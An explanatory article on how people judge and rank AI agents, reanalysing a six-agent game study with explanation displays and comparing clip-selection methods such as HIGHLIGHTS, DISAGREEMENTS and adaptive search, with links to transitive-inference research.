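The agents also chose partly at random among their high-scoring moves, so a rematch could have a different result. Even the worst agent beat the best in 25 of their 1,000 tournament games.

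While a game was running, participants could see how one of the two agents had scored its options. For every square on the board, the network estimated the chances of a win, a loss and a draw, and the score was the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. Three displays showed these scores. The first added a column for each decision, so participants could follow the scores through the game. The second gave each square its own small chart, and the third sorted the scores at each decision from best to worst.

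The ten participants, aged 20 to 68, were recruited through flyers, and only two had a background in computer science. They chose which agents would play, stepped through the game while thinking aloud, filled in a form about what had happened, and rated each agent's expertise from 1 to 5. The researcher then asked whether they were ready to rank the agents or wanted another game and, if so, between which agents.

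### How close were the rankings?

The paper's results table shows how far each participant misplaced each agent, which is enough to rebuild all ten rankings. In the table below, 1 is the truly best agent and 6 the worst, and the participants who watched the most games come first. The last column is calculated from the rankings.

| Participant | Games watched | Ranking, best to worst | Rank loss | Pairs in the wrong order |
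|---|---|---|---|---|
| P04 | 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| P08 | 14 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| P07 | 12 | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| P09 | 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| P03 | 8 | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| P05 | 8 | 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 3 |
| P02 | 7 | 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 6 | 4 | 3 |
| P06 | 6 | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| P01 | 5 | 1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 4 | 6 | 3 |
| P10 | 5 | 2, 3, 4, 1, 6, 5 | 8 | 4 |

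The mean rank loss is 4.0, compared with about 11.7 for guessing. The totals in the paper average 3.8 because they list P05's loss as 4. That seems to be a mistake, since P05's individual errors add up to 6 and only 6 fits the group averages elsewhere in the paper.

Seven of the ten participants had a loss of 4 or less, and a guessed ranking would do that well about one time in 30. P10, who did worst, still beat the average guess, although about 23% of guessed rankings would be at least as good. Participants put an average of 2.9 agents in exactly the right place, compared with an average of one for guessing.

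These ten rankings contain 150 pairs (15 each), of which 129, or 86%, are in the right order. Someone who watched one game for every pair and took the winner to be the better player would be about as accurate. Most participants had watched too few games to do that, so they were learning from how the agents played, or from the explanations, as well as from who won. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

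### Why were the middle agents harder to place?

Seven participants placed the best agent correctly and seven the worst, but only three placed the third agent correctly and only three the fourth. Judging by the rankings, this seems to be only partly because the two middle agents were almost equally good.

| Adjacent pair | Games won by the better agent, out of 1,000 | Participants who ordered the pair correctly |
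|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 726 | 7 of 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 668 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 and 4 | 526 | 7 of 10 |
| 4 and 5 | 592 | 5 of 10 |
| 5 and 6 | 909 | 9 of 10 |

Seven participants put the third agent above the fourth, as many as got the top two in order. The fifth agent caused more trouble. Half of the participants ranked it above the fourth agent, and two of these ranked it above the third as well, which pushed the middle agents down. With ten people per pair, differences of one or two participants mean little, but the table doesn't suggest that people mainly confused the third agent with the fourth. (The fifth agent also did better than the fourth against a random opponent, so it may have looked stronger than its tournament record.)

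An agent's position in the order also affects how often people misplace it, even if all the gaps in skill are the same. People can swap a middle agent with the one above or below it, but the best and worst agents have only one neighbour each. If every adjacent swap were equally likely, people would misplace a middle agent about twice as often as one at the end.

Dodge and colleagues use the term "explanation resolution" for the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people see. They borrowed the idea from microscopy, where resolution is the shortest distance at which two points still look separate. People may need only one game, and no explanation, to tell an expert from a beginner, but to tell two experts apart they may need to see how each one chooses its moves. If two agents are similar enough, no explanation will let people tell them apart.

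One participant, P09, put the third agent above the fourth because the third agent's decisions, as the graphs showed them, made sense. A high-resolution explanation could therefore help people rank agents like these two, which were so evenly matched that the results of games between them would have been little help.

To show how to measure explanation resolution, Dodge and colleagues grouped participants by the displays they had used and averaged the rank loss in each group. The four people who had relied on the display that follows scores through the game had the lowest average loss, 3.5. The highest was 6, from one person who had combined the other two displays. Dodge and colleagues say that the calculation is only a demonstration, and it would be a mistake to draw conclusions about the displays from it. Participants P04 and P05 both spent over 90% of their time with the same display, yet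 P04, who had watched four times as many games, ranked the agents perfectly and P05 had a loss of 6.

Average rank loss is also an awkward measure of resolution because it depends on which agents are in the set. If the six agents had been further apart in skill, the same explanation would have produced a lower loss. A measure closer to the one in microscopy would be the smallest gap in win rate at which, say, three quarters of viewers put two agents in the right order. Estimating it would take pairs of agents with a wide range of gaps and many more than ten people.

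### Choosing games and keeping track

P04 is the only participant who certainly had time for a game between every pair of agents. The others had to choose which agents to watch, and Dodge and colleagues identified several ways they did this.

P01, P03 and P05 spread their games fairly evenly over the agents. With five to eight games, each agent appears only about two or three times. Even sampling also uses as many games on agents that are easy to place as on agents that are hard to place. These three participants had losses of 6, 4 and 6.

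P04 and P10 looked for the best agent first. The approach has four steps:

1. Pick the agent that looks strongest so far.
2. Have it play several of the others.
3. If it holds up, put it at the top of the ranking and set it aside.
4. Repeat with the agents that are left.

Computer scientists call this procedure selection sort, and Dodge and colleagues also call it "king of the hill". The participants with the best and worst results in the study both used it. P04 made no errors and P10 had the highest loss, but P04 watched 34 games and P10 watched five. The procedure depends on getting the first step right, because all the other agents are judged against the one that seems best. P10 planned to have every agent play the one that seemed smartest, but ended up ranking the second-best agent first and the best one fourth.

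P06 took an approach nobody had expected and ran the games side by side, opening one for each agent against the same opponent, with the opponent always moving first. P06 then advanced every game by two decisions and compared the agents' explanations before advancing them all again. This took 357 switches between agents, more than 20 times as many as any other participant made. Because all the agents faced the same difficulty and had reached the same stage of the game, differences in their scores were more likely to reflect the agents themselves.

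The method also let P06 catch a mistake. At first P06 thought that a steep slope in the display of sorted scores meant a good agent, but dropped the idea after a few more rounds because it didn't fit. P06's final ranking swapped agents 1 and 2, and agents 3 and 4, but was otherwise correct. This is a good result from six games, though P07 reached the same ranking from twelve games without the synchronised method.

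Two participants kept their own records in addition to the forms. P09 first drew up a tentative ranking, then made a small diagram for each agent that listed its possible opponents in that order, with the results of any games against them. The diagrams showed which pairs P09 had not seen and which wins had been hard fought. P09 used them to choose a few more games and then gave a perfect ranking.

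P08 listed the winners but not the losers, so an agent that had lost every game looked the same on the list as one that had not played. When P08 noticed that the worst agent had never won, the researcher asked whether it was bad or simply unwatched. P08 thought it was unwatched, although it had played in three of the seven games so far. This confusion may well explain why P08 put it fifth in the final ranking, above the fourth agent.

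### Many games or careful study?

Participants had two hours, so watching more games left less time for each. Dodge and colleagues divided nine of the ten participants into two groups by how they spent the time. The tenth, P03, watched few games but did not spend long on them.

| Group | Participants | Games watched | Agents in the right place, average | Rank loss, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
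| Many games | P04, P07, P08, P09 | 12–34 | 4.25 | 2.0 |
| Few games, studied closely | P01, P02, P05, P06, P10 | 5–8 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

Watching many games may have helped participants, but these data don't establish it. If the nine losses were assigned to the two groups at random, the group that watched many games would do at least this well about 5% of the time. The two perfect rankings also account for most of the gap. P07 and P08 each had a loss of 4, no better than P02 and P06, who watched about half as many games. Participants also chose how to spend their time, so those who watched many games may already have been quicker at understanding the game.

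There is a good reason to expect more games to help, however. Dodge and colleagues call it an underdog victory when the lower-ranked agent wins, and someone who watches few games has little protection against one. P10 saw the best agent only once, in a game that it lost to the third-best. This was bad luck, because the best agent won 837 of the 1,000 tournament games between them. The game also came with explanations from the winner only, so P10 never saw how the best agent scored its moves. P10 suspected that the agent might be better than it had looked and wished for another game with it, but still ranked it fourth. (The paper's text has it in third place, but its table shows fourth.)

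P04 saw many more upsets than P10 and was not misled. The lower-ranked agent won 24% of P04's 34 games, or about eight, and in one of them the worst agent beat the best. Someone who had seen only that game might have reversed the whole ranking. P04 also saw the best agent beat the worst four times, so the upset was clearly an exception. P09 also understood the risk of relying on a single game and, when asked how more time would have helped, talked about replaying some games to see if the results were the same.

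Participants who studied a few games closely made better comments on the agents. They noticed, for example, that an agent had given low scores to obvious defensive moves. Those who watched many games declined to name anything in the explanation that had helped them, or answered "Nothing", about three times each on average. This is a problem for researchers who want to evaluate explanations, because the group that ranked the agents best said the least about what had helped them. That group may still have used the explanations, since the logs recorded them moving the cursor over the displays.

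Controlling what people see would avoid some of these difficulties. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) used 12 mutant agents in three tasks of four games each, set fixed time limits, and showed every participant the same moves. But it reports only the task in which people predicted an agent's next move, so it gives no new figure for ranking.

### Ratings after each game

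The participants' ratings from 1 to 5 can also be used to order the agents. When Dodge and colleagues averaged each agent's ratings, the averages followed the true order more closely than the final rankings seemed to. The researchers therefore ask whether it is better to collect judgements along the way, at the end, or both.

The comparison is not quite fair to the final rankings. The ratings are averaged over ten people, which cancels many individual mistakes, while the final rankings were scored by the share of participants who put each agent in exactly the right place. Averaging the final ranks in the same way gives 1.5, 2.0, 3.2, 4.3, 4.3 and 5.7 for agents 1 to 6, which is the true order except for a tie between the fourth and fifth agents. So the ratings may have been only slightly more accurate than the final rankings.

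One could test whether ratings help an individual by sorting the agents by each participant's own average ratings and calculating the rank loss of that order. The paper doesn't report this analysis, though the data for it should exist. Many agents would probably tie in the rankings of people who saw only five games, since they rated each agent once or twice on a five-point scale.

One practical advantage of ratings is that people give them while the game is still fresh in their minds. Ratings also turn a pairwise comparison into a separate value for each agent, and experiments on how people learn an order suggest that the mind does something similar.

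### Inferring an order in the laboratory

Transitive inference is concluding that A ranks above C after learning that A ranks above B and B above C. People may do this without reasoning logically. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, a review, describes adults who learned pairs from a longer order by trial and error, without being told the task's purpose. When they later had to choose between B and D, which they had never seen together, they reliably chose B, as other animals do.

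There are two main accounts of how people turn pairs into one order. In the first, people store a value for each item and compare the values of any two items they meet. In the second, they remember the pairs and link them, going from A to B and from B to C. If people compare values, items far apart in the order should be easier to tell apart than close ones, because their values differ more. If people link pairs, distant items should be harder to tell apart, because people have to recall more links and could fail at any of them.

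Ciranka, Linde-Domingo and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations*, tested this with eight pictures in a hidden order. In one of their experiments, 49 people saw two pictures at a time and chose the one they thought had the higher value, 420 times in all. They found out whether they were right only when the two pictures were neighbours in the order. On the other pairs, whose order they had to infer, they were right 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

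People found pairs that were far apart in the order easier than close ones, as the account based on stored values predicts. Adding linked pairs to the statistical model of people's choices made it fit worse. People remembered neighbouring pairs to some extent, but there was no sign that they used those memories to work out the rest of the order.

The 70.9% accuracy covers the whole session, including the early trials when people knew little. It excludes 11 of the 60 participants because they were not clearly above chance by the end.

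In the simplest model of stored values, each comparison raises the winner's value and lowers the loser's. This fails when people learn only from neighbouring pairs. Suppose the order is A, B, C, D. A always wins and D always loses, so their values move apart. B and C each win half of their comparisons, so both values stay near the middle and the model cannot separate them. Someone who ranked agents by counting their wins without considering the opponents would have the same problem.

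Ciranka and colleagues solved this by making the change depend on how surprising the result is. If *i* beats *j*, the new values are

*Q*(*i*) + α[1 − *d* − *Q*(*i*)] for the winner, and

*Q*(*j*) + α[−1 + *d* − *Q*(*j*)] for the loser.

Here *Q* is an item's current value, α is the learning rate and *d* is proportional to *Q*(*i*) − *Q*(*j*), the winner's lead before the comparison. When a strong item beats a weak one, *d* is large and the values hardly change. B loses only to A, which is strong, and C beats only D, which is weak. These results lower B's value and raise C's only slightly, so B ends up above C.

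Many participants also learned mainly about one item in each pair. Across three experiments, 128 people learned from neighbouring pairs only. Half of them changed their estimate of the winner and practically ignored the loser, and another 15 did the reverse. Simulations showed that such a rule works better than updating both items when the feedback covers only neighbours. But it bunches the values together at the top, so people find high-ranked items harder to tell apart than low-ranked ones. This is a problem for someone choosing a product, who mostly needs to tell the best ones apart. The six-agent rankings fit this pattern, with three mistakes on the top two agents and one on the bottom two, but the bottom two were also much further apart in skill.

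The same rankings show the effect of distance. Participants put adjacent agents in the right order 72% of the time, agents two places apart 88%, agents three places apart 93%, and agents further apart every time. Some of this would appear in any set of roughly correct rankings, because reversing two distant agents also means misplacing some of the agents between them. The pattern is therefore consistent with stored values but, unlike the laboratory experiments, doesn't test stored values against linked pairs.

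*Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* (Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues, 2015) describes another model, betasort, which gives every item an uncertain position on a line. Each trial changes the positions of all the items, including those that are not on the screen. If people do this with agents, a surprising game between two of them could change where a viewer places the other four.

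### Orders that are consistent but wrong

People watching agents usually see each pair a few times at most. The closest experiment is in Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*. They showed 77 people eight pictures, each standing for a film. The films were ranked by box-office success, but participants were not shown the ranking. Participants saw only 8 of the 28 possible pairs, four times each, with bars showing how far apart the two films were. They then judged all 28 pairs ten times without feedback.

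The average results followed a familiar pattern, with accuracy rising by about four percentage points for each extra place between two films, and films at either end of the order being easier to judge than those in the middle. But only eight people judged every pair correctly most of the time. Another 64 made mistakes, but each person's answers still formed a consistent order, though the wrong one. Only five gave answers that contained a cycle.

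People also tended to repeat their mistakes. Of the 69 people who got at least one pair wrong, 54 gave the same wrong answer all ten times on some pair. For the third and fourth films, the group was right 67% of the time, but this average combined some people who were nearly always right with others who were nearly always wrong.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people construct an order early and interpret the pairs in light of it. The researchers simulated several models in which each item has its own stored value. The models matched the group averages, but most of the simulated people had the right overall order and made scattered, contradictory errors. This is evidence against the simplest stored-value models, at least when people learn from so few examples.

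People may have arrived at some of the wrong orders without distorting what they saw. If they remembered only which film did better in each of the eight pairs, 494 different orders would fit. Only the sizes of the differences, shown by the bars, single out the true one. A person who remembered every winner but not the margins could therefore settle on a wrong order without being mistaken about any pair. People would still have to settle on one order and stick to it, as Liu and colleagues argue.

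P01 and P10 had a similar gap in their evidence when they ranked six agents after five games. Connecting six agents takes at least five pairs, and even when five pairs do connect them, the results usually fit several orders.

### How agents differ from pictures

Laboratory tasks generally give people much better information than agents do. In the experiment with 49 people, every neighbouring pair came up 24 times and the feedback was always true. Ciranka and colleagues made the feedback true only about 80% of the time in another of their experiments. The 31 participants were right on 71.4% of the pairs they had to infer, so unreliable feedback did not stop them learning the order. But they saw each neighbouring pair 40 times, which gave the errors a chance to average out.

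In the six-agent tournament, the better of two adjacent agents won only 68% of the games on average, and most participants watched fewer than ten games. Participants saw who won each game, but nobody told them whether they were right about which agent was better. People who watched the clips of three robots had even less information, because they had to decide for themselves which robot had done better in each clip.

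Unlike arbitrary pictures, agents show some of their skill in how they behave. A viewer can notice that an agent missed a defensive move even in a game it wins. This probably explains how participants put 86% of the pairs in the right order after so few games.

Without feedback, people may take consistency in their judgements as a sign that they are right. This is a poor check, because the 64 people with wrong orders were also consistent. Asking them again would not have helped much, since most would have repeated their mistakes. Asking other people is more promising, at least if they don't all watch the same unlucky game, because the wrong orders differed a good deal between people even though everyone had seen the same pairs.

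## How does the choice of what to show affect whether the order is recovered?

In the experiment with three robots, people judged pairs and ranked the robots more accurately when the clips showed them behaving differently. But the scenario with the greatest contrast may be one where the worse agent happens to win. Comparing three or more agents adds another problem. If an algorithm chooses the clips separately for each pair, viewers never see all the agents in the same situation.

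Researchers have used four main ways of choosing clips.

| Method | Scenarios shown | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | Any, drawn at random | A way to run the agents |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Moments when one agent's choice matters most | That agent's estimates of how good each action is |
| DISAGREEMENTS | Moments when two agents choose different actions | The same estimates from both agents, and a fixed list of actions |
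| Adaptive search | Runs in which two agents act and end up as differently as possible | A simulator that lets the search control the surroundings |

### Important moments of a single agent

Random scenarios mostly show routine behaviour. For example, Du and colleagues point out that watching a self-driving car on a straight road, with no other drivers to deal with, tells a viewer little about how it would act in a dangerous situation.

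HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, looks for moments when the choice of action makes a large difference. It works with agents that compute a Q-value for every action, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes it. In the version that Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, used for comparison, the importance of a state *s* is

Im(*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*₁) − *Q*(*s*, *a*₂),

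where *a*₁ is the action with the highest Q-value and *a*₂ the one with the second highest. When a car reaches its motorway exit, the gap is large because driving past would cause a long delay. On an empty stretch of road, either lane may do, so the gap is small. The algorithm cuts a clip around each of the most important states and avoids near-duplicates.

HIGHLIGHTS videos are still a standard baseline, and *From Actions to Words* compared its written summaries with them. However, HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips for each agent separately, which can make agents hard to compare. Two competent agents may face their most important choices at the same moments and make the same choices, so their videos look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. If the videos show different moments, viewers don't learn what either agent would have done in the other's situation.

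### Moments when two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir designed DISAGREEMENTS to solve this problem. They define a disagreement state as any state *s* in which the two policies choose different actions, π₁(*s*) ≠ π₂(*s*). The algorithm collects these states while the agents play:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. In every state, the algorithm also checks which action the second agent would take.
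2. When the two actions differ, the second agent branches off and plays on by itself for a few steps. The algorithm records where each agent ends up.
3. The second agent then returns to the branching point and follows the leader until the next disagreement.
4. After a set number of games, the algorithm ranks the disagreements by importance and turns the top few into clips. It leaves out clips that start or end in the same state as another, or that overlap too much.

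One could measure importance by how strongly each agent's Q-values favour its own action over the other's. Amitai and Amir considered this, but two agents can differ sharply on one move and meet again a few steps later with nothing much changed. They therefore proposed comparing the states at the ends of the two branches. Since different agents' Q-values may be on different scales, they first divide each agent's values by its largest absolute value. The value of a state to an agent, *V*(*s*), is then the highest scaled Q-value among the actions available there. If the leader (L) ends up in state *s*₁ and the second agent (D) in state *s*₂, the importance of the disagreement is

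|[*V*_L(*s*₁) + *V*_D(*s*₁)] − [*V*_L(*s*₂) + *V*_D(*s*₂)]|.

Under this formula, if each agent values its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.5, both sums are 1.4 and the importance is zero. Disagreements score highly when both agents' estimates favour the same end state, meaning that one agent has ended up worse off even by its own estimate. These disagreements are useful for finding the better agent, but their scores depend on estimates that may be wrong.

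Amitai and Amir tested the algorithm on Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. Their three agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points over ten games. The weakest had trained for half as long as the others, and the middle one had a poorer view of oncoming cars. The researchers recruited 74 people through Mechanical Turk, paid them $3 plus 10 cents for each correct answer, and randomly assigned them to watch either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS videos. Participants judged which agent was better in each of the three pairs.

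People who watched DISAGREEMENTS videos were right significantly more often on every pair than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos. The p-values were about 0.00002 for each of the two pairs that included the best agent, and 0.018 for the pair that didn't, whose scores differed by only 10%. Some participants who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos rejected the best agent because it looked indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect this impression came from a single clip of the frog leaping between logs.

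The DISAGREEMENTS group's advantage may have come partly from seeing more footage. For each pair, this group watched two videos, one with each agent as the leader, and both agents appeared in both videos. The HIGHLIGHTS group watched one video of each agent. Every video had five clips, so the DISAGREEMENTS group saw each agent in ten clips, compared with five for the HIGHLIGHTS group.

The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence, even though one was much more accurate. An evaluator therefore can't rely on viewers to notice when their clips are uninformative.

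Each participant judged all three pairs of Frogger agents but did not rank the three, and the researchers did not tell participants when an agent reappeared in another pair. It should still be possible to count from the data how many people got the whole order right and how many produced a cycle. Amitai and Amir left the comparison of more than two agents to future work.

Their second study had more mixed results. It asked 45 people which of two simulated cars showed more of a certain trait, and this time everyone watched both kinds of video. In one pair, the first car was rewarded for speed and for driving in the right-hand lane, at the bottom of the screen, and the second for keeping its distance from other cars. Participants did better on this pair with DISAGREEMENTS (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the second car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one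 question about another pair, they did somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.187). In some of those clips, a car that normally kept well behind the one in front had an empty lane, so it drove fast and seemed less careful. A few unlucky clips can therefore mislead people with either method.

### Searching for contrasting scenarios

DISAGREEMENTS works for Frogger because the frog has only a few possible moves. The robots in the experiment by Du and colleagues have continuous actions, such as a speed that can take any value within a range. If one robot chooses 0.50 metres per second and the other 0.51, they count as disagreeing. Nearly every state becomes a disagreement state, so the test no longer identifies the useful ones. Counting only differences above a threshold would help, but the choice of clips could then depend heavily on the threshold,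 which someone would have to tune by hand for every task.

Adaptive search instead measures how much two robots differ over a whole run, and looks for runs where the difference is large:

1. The simulator creates two copies of a scenario, one for each robot, with the same starting state.
2. At each step, the search chooses how the surroundings change, which in this case means the movements of a crowd of ten people. It makes the same choice in both copies, and each robot responds according to its own policy.
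3. The search receives a reward for differences between the robots.
4. A tree search uses these rewards to choose the crowd's movements in later runs. It explores many sequences of movements and spends more time on those that have paid off so far.
5. A list stores the *K* runs with the highest total reward. Once it is full, each new run either replaces the lowest one or drops out.

A given sequence of crowd movements always produces the same run, so any difference between the two copies must come from the robots' policies.

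While both robots are still moving, the reward at each step is the difference between their actions,

*d*ₐ = Σᵢ (π₁(*s*)[*i*] − π₂(*s*)[*i*])²,

where *i* runs over the components of an action. Once either robot reaches its goal, the reward is α*d*ₛ, where

*d*ₛ = Σᵢ (*s*₁[*i*] − *s*₂[*i*])²

is the difference between the robots' final states and α is a constant that sets its weight. If time runs out first, an optional rule of thumb supplies the final reward.

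Differences in action alone are not enough. If one robot repeatedly steps forward and back while the other steps back and forward, their actions are opposite at every step, but they are never more than two steps apart, so viewers would see little contrast. The reward for different end states favours runs where one robot has arrived and the other is still far away.

Du and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the three pairs from each of two starting positions. They used the best run from each search, which gave six clips. For the random clips, they drew the crowd's movements uniformly at random.

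Both formulas give the same result if you swap the two robots. The search therefore looks for contrast regardless of which robot is doing better, and viewers have to work that out themselves.

### Why random clips stop separating good agents

Viewers found the contrast helpful. They rated 56% of their pairwise choices "Very Easy" with adaptive search, compared with 28% with random clips. Their ratings after ranking the three robots suggest that the contrast helped mainly with the top two.

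| Pair, in the participant's own ranking | Agreed it was easy, random clips | Agreed it was easy, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Worst and middle | 80% | about 70% |
| Middle and best | 35% | about 80% |

With 40 rankings of each kind, the difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the difference in the second row is too large for that. People who ranked the robots wrongly were rating the wrong pairs. Even so, random clips seem to have given people a clear sense that one robot was bad, but very little sense of which of the other two was better.

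Du and colleagues explain that good agents behave alike in most scenarios, so a random clip is unlikely to show a difference between them. In a simple model of this, two agents each succeed or fail independently, and the worse one fails twice as often as the better one.

| | Weak robots | Good robots |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates, worse and better robot | 40% and 20% | 4% and 2% |
| Random clip shows only the worse robot failing | 32% | 3.9% |
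| Random clip shows only the better robot failing | 12% | 1.9% |
| Random clip shows no difference | 56% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy after one clip, guessing if there is no difference | 60% | 51% |

The worse of the two good robots is still twice as likely to fail, but a random clip is now almost useless for telling them apart. Six random clips would show a difference between the weak robots 97% of the time, but between the good ones only 30% of the time. A viewer would need 12 clips to have an even chance of seeing a difference between the good robots.

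Adaptive search can find the rare scenarios that separate good robots, but this may not be enough. In the model, the better robot fails in about one in three of those scenarios, so someone who watched one at random would be right about 67% of the time. This is much better than 51%, but well below the 95% that participants achieved with adaptive search.

The assumption that failures are independent may explain the gap. If the better robot fails only where the worse one also fails, it does better in every scenario where their results differ. This is plausible for three versions of one learner, where the later ones may no longer make the earlier ones' mistakes, but less so for rival products trained separately. Adaptive search may therefore work less well for the people who most need it, such as a buyer comparing cars from different makers.

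### When the most divergent clip is misleading

Suppose two agents face ten equally common scenarios. Agent A scores 10 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth. Agent B scores 8 in the nine and 9 in the tenth. A has the higher average, 9.0 against 8.1, and wins nine of the ten scenarios. But the scores differ by 2 points in the scenarios that A wins and by 9 in the one that B wins. If behaviour differs most where the scores do, adaptive search will pick the tenth scenario and viewers will see B winning easily. A clip of a randomly chosen scenario would show A winning 90% of the time.

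Showing several clips can correct this, though how many are needed depends on how viewers combine them. If they count wins, the three most divergent scenarios are enough, because A wins two to one. But people also notice how convincing a win is, and someone who adds up the margins would favour B until the sixth clip, when A's five small wins total 10 points against 9 for B's one large win.

Experiments with language models suggest that several carefully chosen examples can recover the order well. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, had an algorithm choose ten prompts for each pair of models, looking for those where the two answers differed most in meaning. Thirteen postgraduate volunteers then judged the answers. In one test, the researchers ranked seven models on mathematical reasoning and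 took their order by accuracy on GSM8K, a large set of school maths problems, as the true order. The ranking from the chosen prompts had a rank loss of 2, compared with 6 for random prompts and an average of 16 for guessing. The only error was a swap of the two worst models, which had solved 11.3% and 13.5% of the problems. But each method produced only one ranking, so some of the difference may be luck.

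Feng and colleagues also made the algorithm avoid prompts similar to ones it had already picked. Without this rule, four of the ten prompts for one pair of models in a writing test were about poetry. Using several clips is a much weaker safeguard if they all show the same kind of situation. In the example with A and B, three variants of the tenth scenario would only make viewers more certain that B is better.

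A method can give consistent results and still have this problem. A search on A and B, for example, would return the tenth scenario every time. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, ranked ten reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers. For each pair of reward models, they chose the ten cases on which the two disagreed most. The judge was a language model, which agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 cases. The rankings hardly changed over five runs with new prompts, whereas rankings from randomly chosen cases varied much more. But the rankings from the most contentious cases differed substantially from those of a standard benchmark. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark overestimates some models. It could also mean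 that the most contentious cases are unrepresentative.

Another remedy is to multiply the difference in each scenario by the scenario's probability. This alone doesn't help in the example, because all ten scenarios are equally common. One would also have to group the nine similar scenarios as one kind, with a probability of 0.9. This kind then gets a weight of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for the tenth scenario, so the first clip shows A winning. But adaptive search squares the differences, which gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 against 0.1 × 81 = 8.1, so the tenth scenario comes first again. It may be easier to show one clip of each kind and tell viewers how often that kind occurs.

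Some evidence supports mixing different kinds of clip. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, showed 82 people several types of video summary. Some contained only situations that the agent met often, some only rare ones, and some half of each. Another had one clip of every type the researchers had defined. According to Amitai and Amir, people understood an agent's abilities most accurately when they saw a combination, though no single type was clearly best. The study tested how well people understood agents, but not how well they ranked them.

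One could also search separately for scenarios that each agent wins. Du and colleagues describe an earlier method, differential adaptive stress testing, which looks for scenarios where one chosen agent fails and the other does not. Running it once in each direction would show viewers the worst failures that can be found for each agent. If a long search found many failures by one agent and almost none by the other, that would be useful evidence, although the number found does not measure how often each agent fails in normal use.

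Some contrasting clips don't show that either agent is better. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied simulated cars that had to move into a lane with another car in it. A cautious car can slow down and merge behind the other car, while a faster one can merge in front. A search for clips where the agents behave differently would readily pick this scenario, even though both cars are competent.

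Gajcin and colleagues therefore separate differences in preference from differences in ability. They count a disagreement as one of preference if it meets three conditions:

1. The agents' Q-values strongly favour the actions they chose.
2. The agents give similar values to the situation in which they disagree.
3. After a set number of steps, each agent gives its own outcome about as high a value as the other agent gives its outcome.

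They used this test to find differences in preference and explain them to users. Someone who wants to rank agents by skill could use it to remove clips that show differences in preference. The test would not be fully reliable, because a poor agent may overestimate how well it is doing, and its mistakes would then look like preferences.

### Clips without a common scenario

Clips chosen pair by pair can mislead people about the order even if the better agent wins every clip. This invented example shows the scores three robots might get on two clips with a difficult crowd and one with an easy crowd.

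| Clip | Crowd | Worst robot | Middle robot | Best robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and middle | Difficult | 1 | 4 | – |
| Middle and best | Difficult | – | 2 | 6 |
| Worst and best | Easy | 7 | – | 10 |
| Average | | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Someone who remembers which robot won each clip will get the order right. But someone who forms an overall impression of each robot may put the worst one above the middle one, because the worst one had an easy crowd in one of its clips. The laboratory studies of how people learn an order suggest that many people keep a separate value for each item. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the middle robot would often have looked good in one clip and bad in another, since adaptive search selects for a large contrast in every pair. This may be one reason people ranked the robots less accurately than they judged pairs.

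Enlarging every contrast also makes it hard to tell how far apart the agents are. In the maths test by Feng and colleagues, the seven models were spread over 355 rating points with the chosen prompts and only 81 with random ones. The larger spread made the order clearer, but the rating gaps did not match the differences in the models' accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo solved 92.7% of the GSM8K problems and OpenChat-3.5 solved 77.3%, yet their ratings were only 25 points apart. ChatGLM3-6B solved 72.3% and was rated 114 points below OpenChat-3.5.

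Luo and colleagues' results show a similar effect. Their best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its selected cases and their worst on only 24.9%. In each of these cases, two models prefer different answers and exactly one of them can agree with the judge, so the average over all the models has to be close to 50%, and here it is 49.9%. The worst model may therefore be wrong less than three quarters of the time in general. In the same way, a competent agent can look bad if most of its clips show it losing to slightly better ones.

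Du and colleagues suggest running one search with all the agents together, which they think may convey the overall order more accurately. Six agents would need one search instead of 15, and viewers would see all of them facing the same crowd. But finding a scenario that distinguishes all the agents may be much harder, and nobody appears to have tested the idea since 2023.

The simplest way to extend the reward would be to add up the squared differences for all pairs, but this can make the middle agent hard to tell apart from the best or the worst. Suppose three robots end up at different points along the same route, with the worst at 0, the best at 1 and the middle one at *x*. The sum is 1 + *x*² + (1 − *x*)². It is lowest, at 1.5, when the middle robot is halfway between the others, and highest, at 2, when it is level with one of them, so the search would favour scenarios in which two of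 the three robots look the same. Using the smallest difference between any two robots as the reward would avoid this, because that difference is largest when the robots are evenly spaced.

A simpler option, which needs no new search, is to run the remaining robots in the scenario already found for each pair and show them all side by side. With three robots, this would give three clips, each showing all three robots. Because the search would not have involved the third robot, its run might also make the clips a little more representative. The same approach could be used with random clips.

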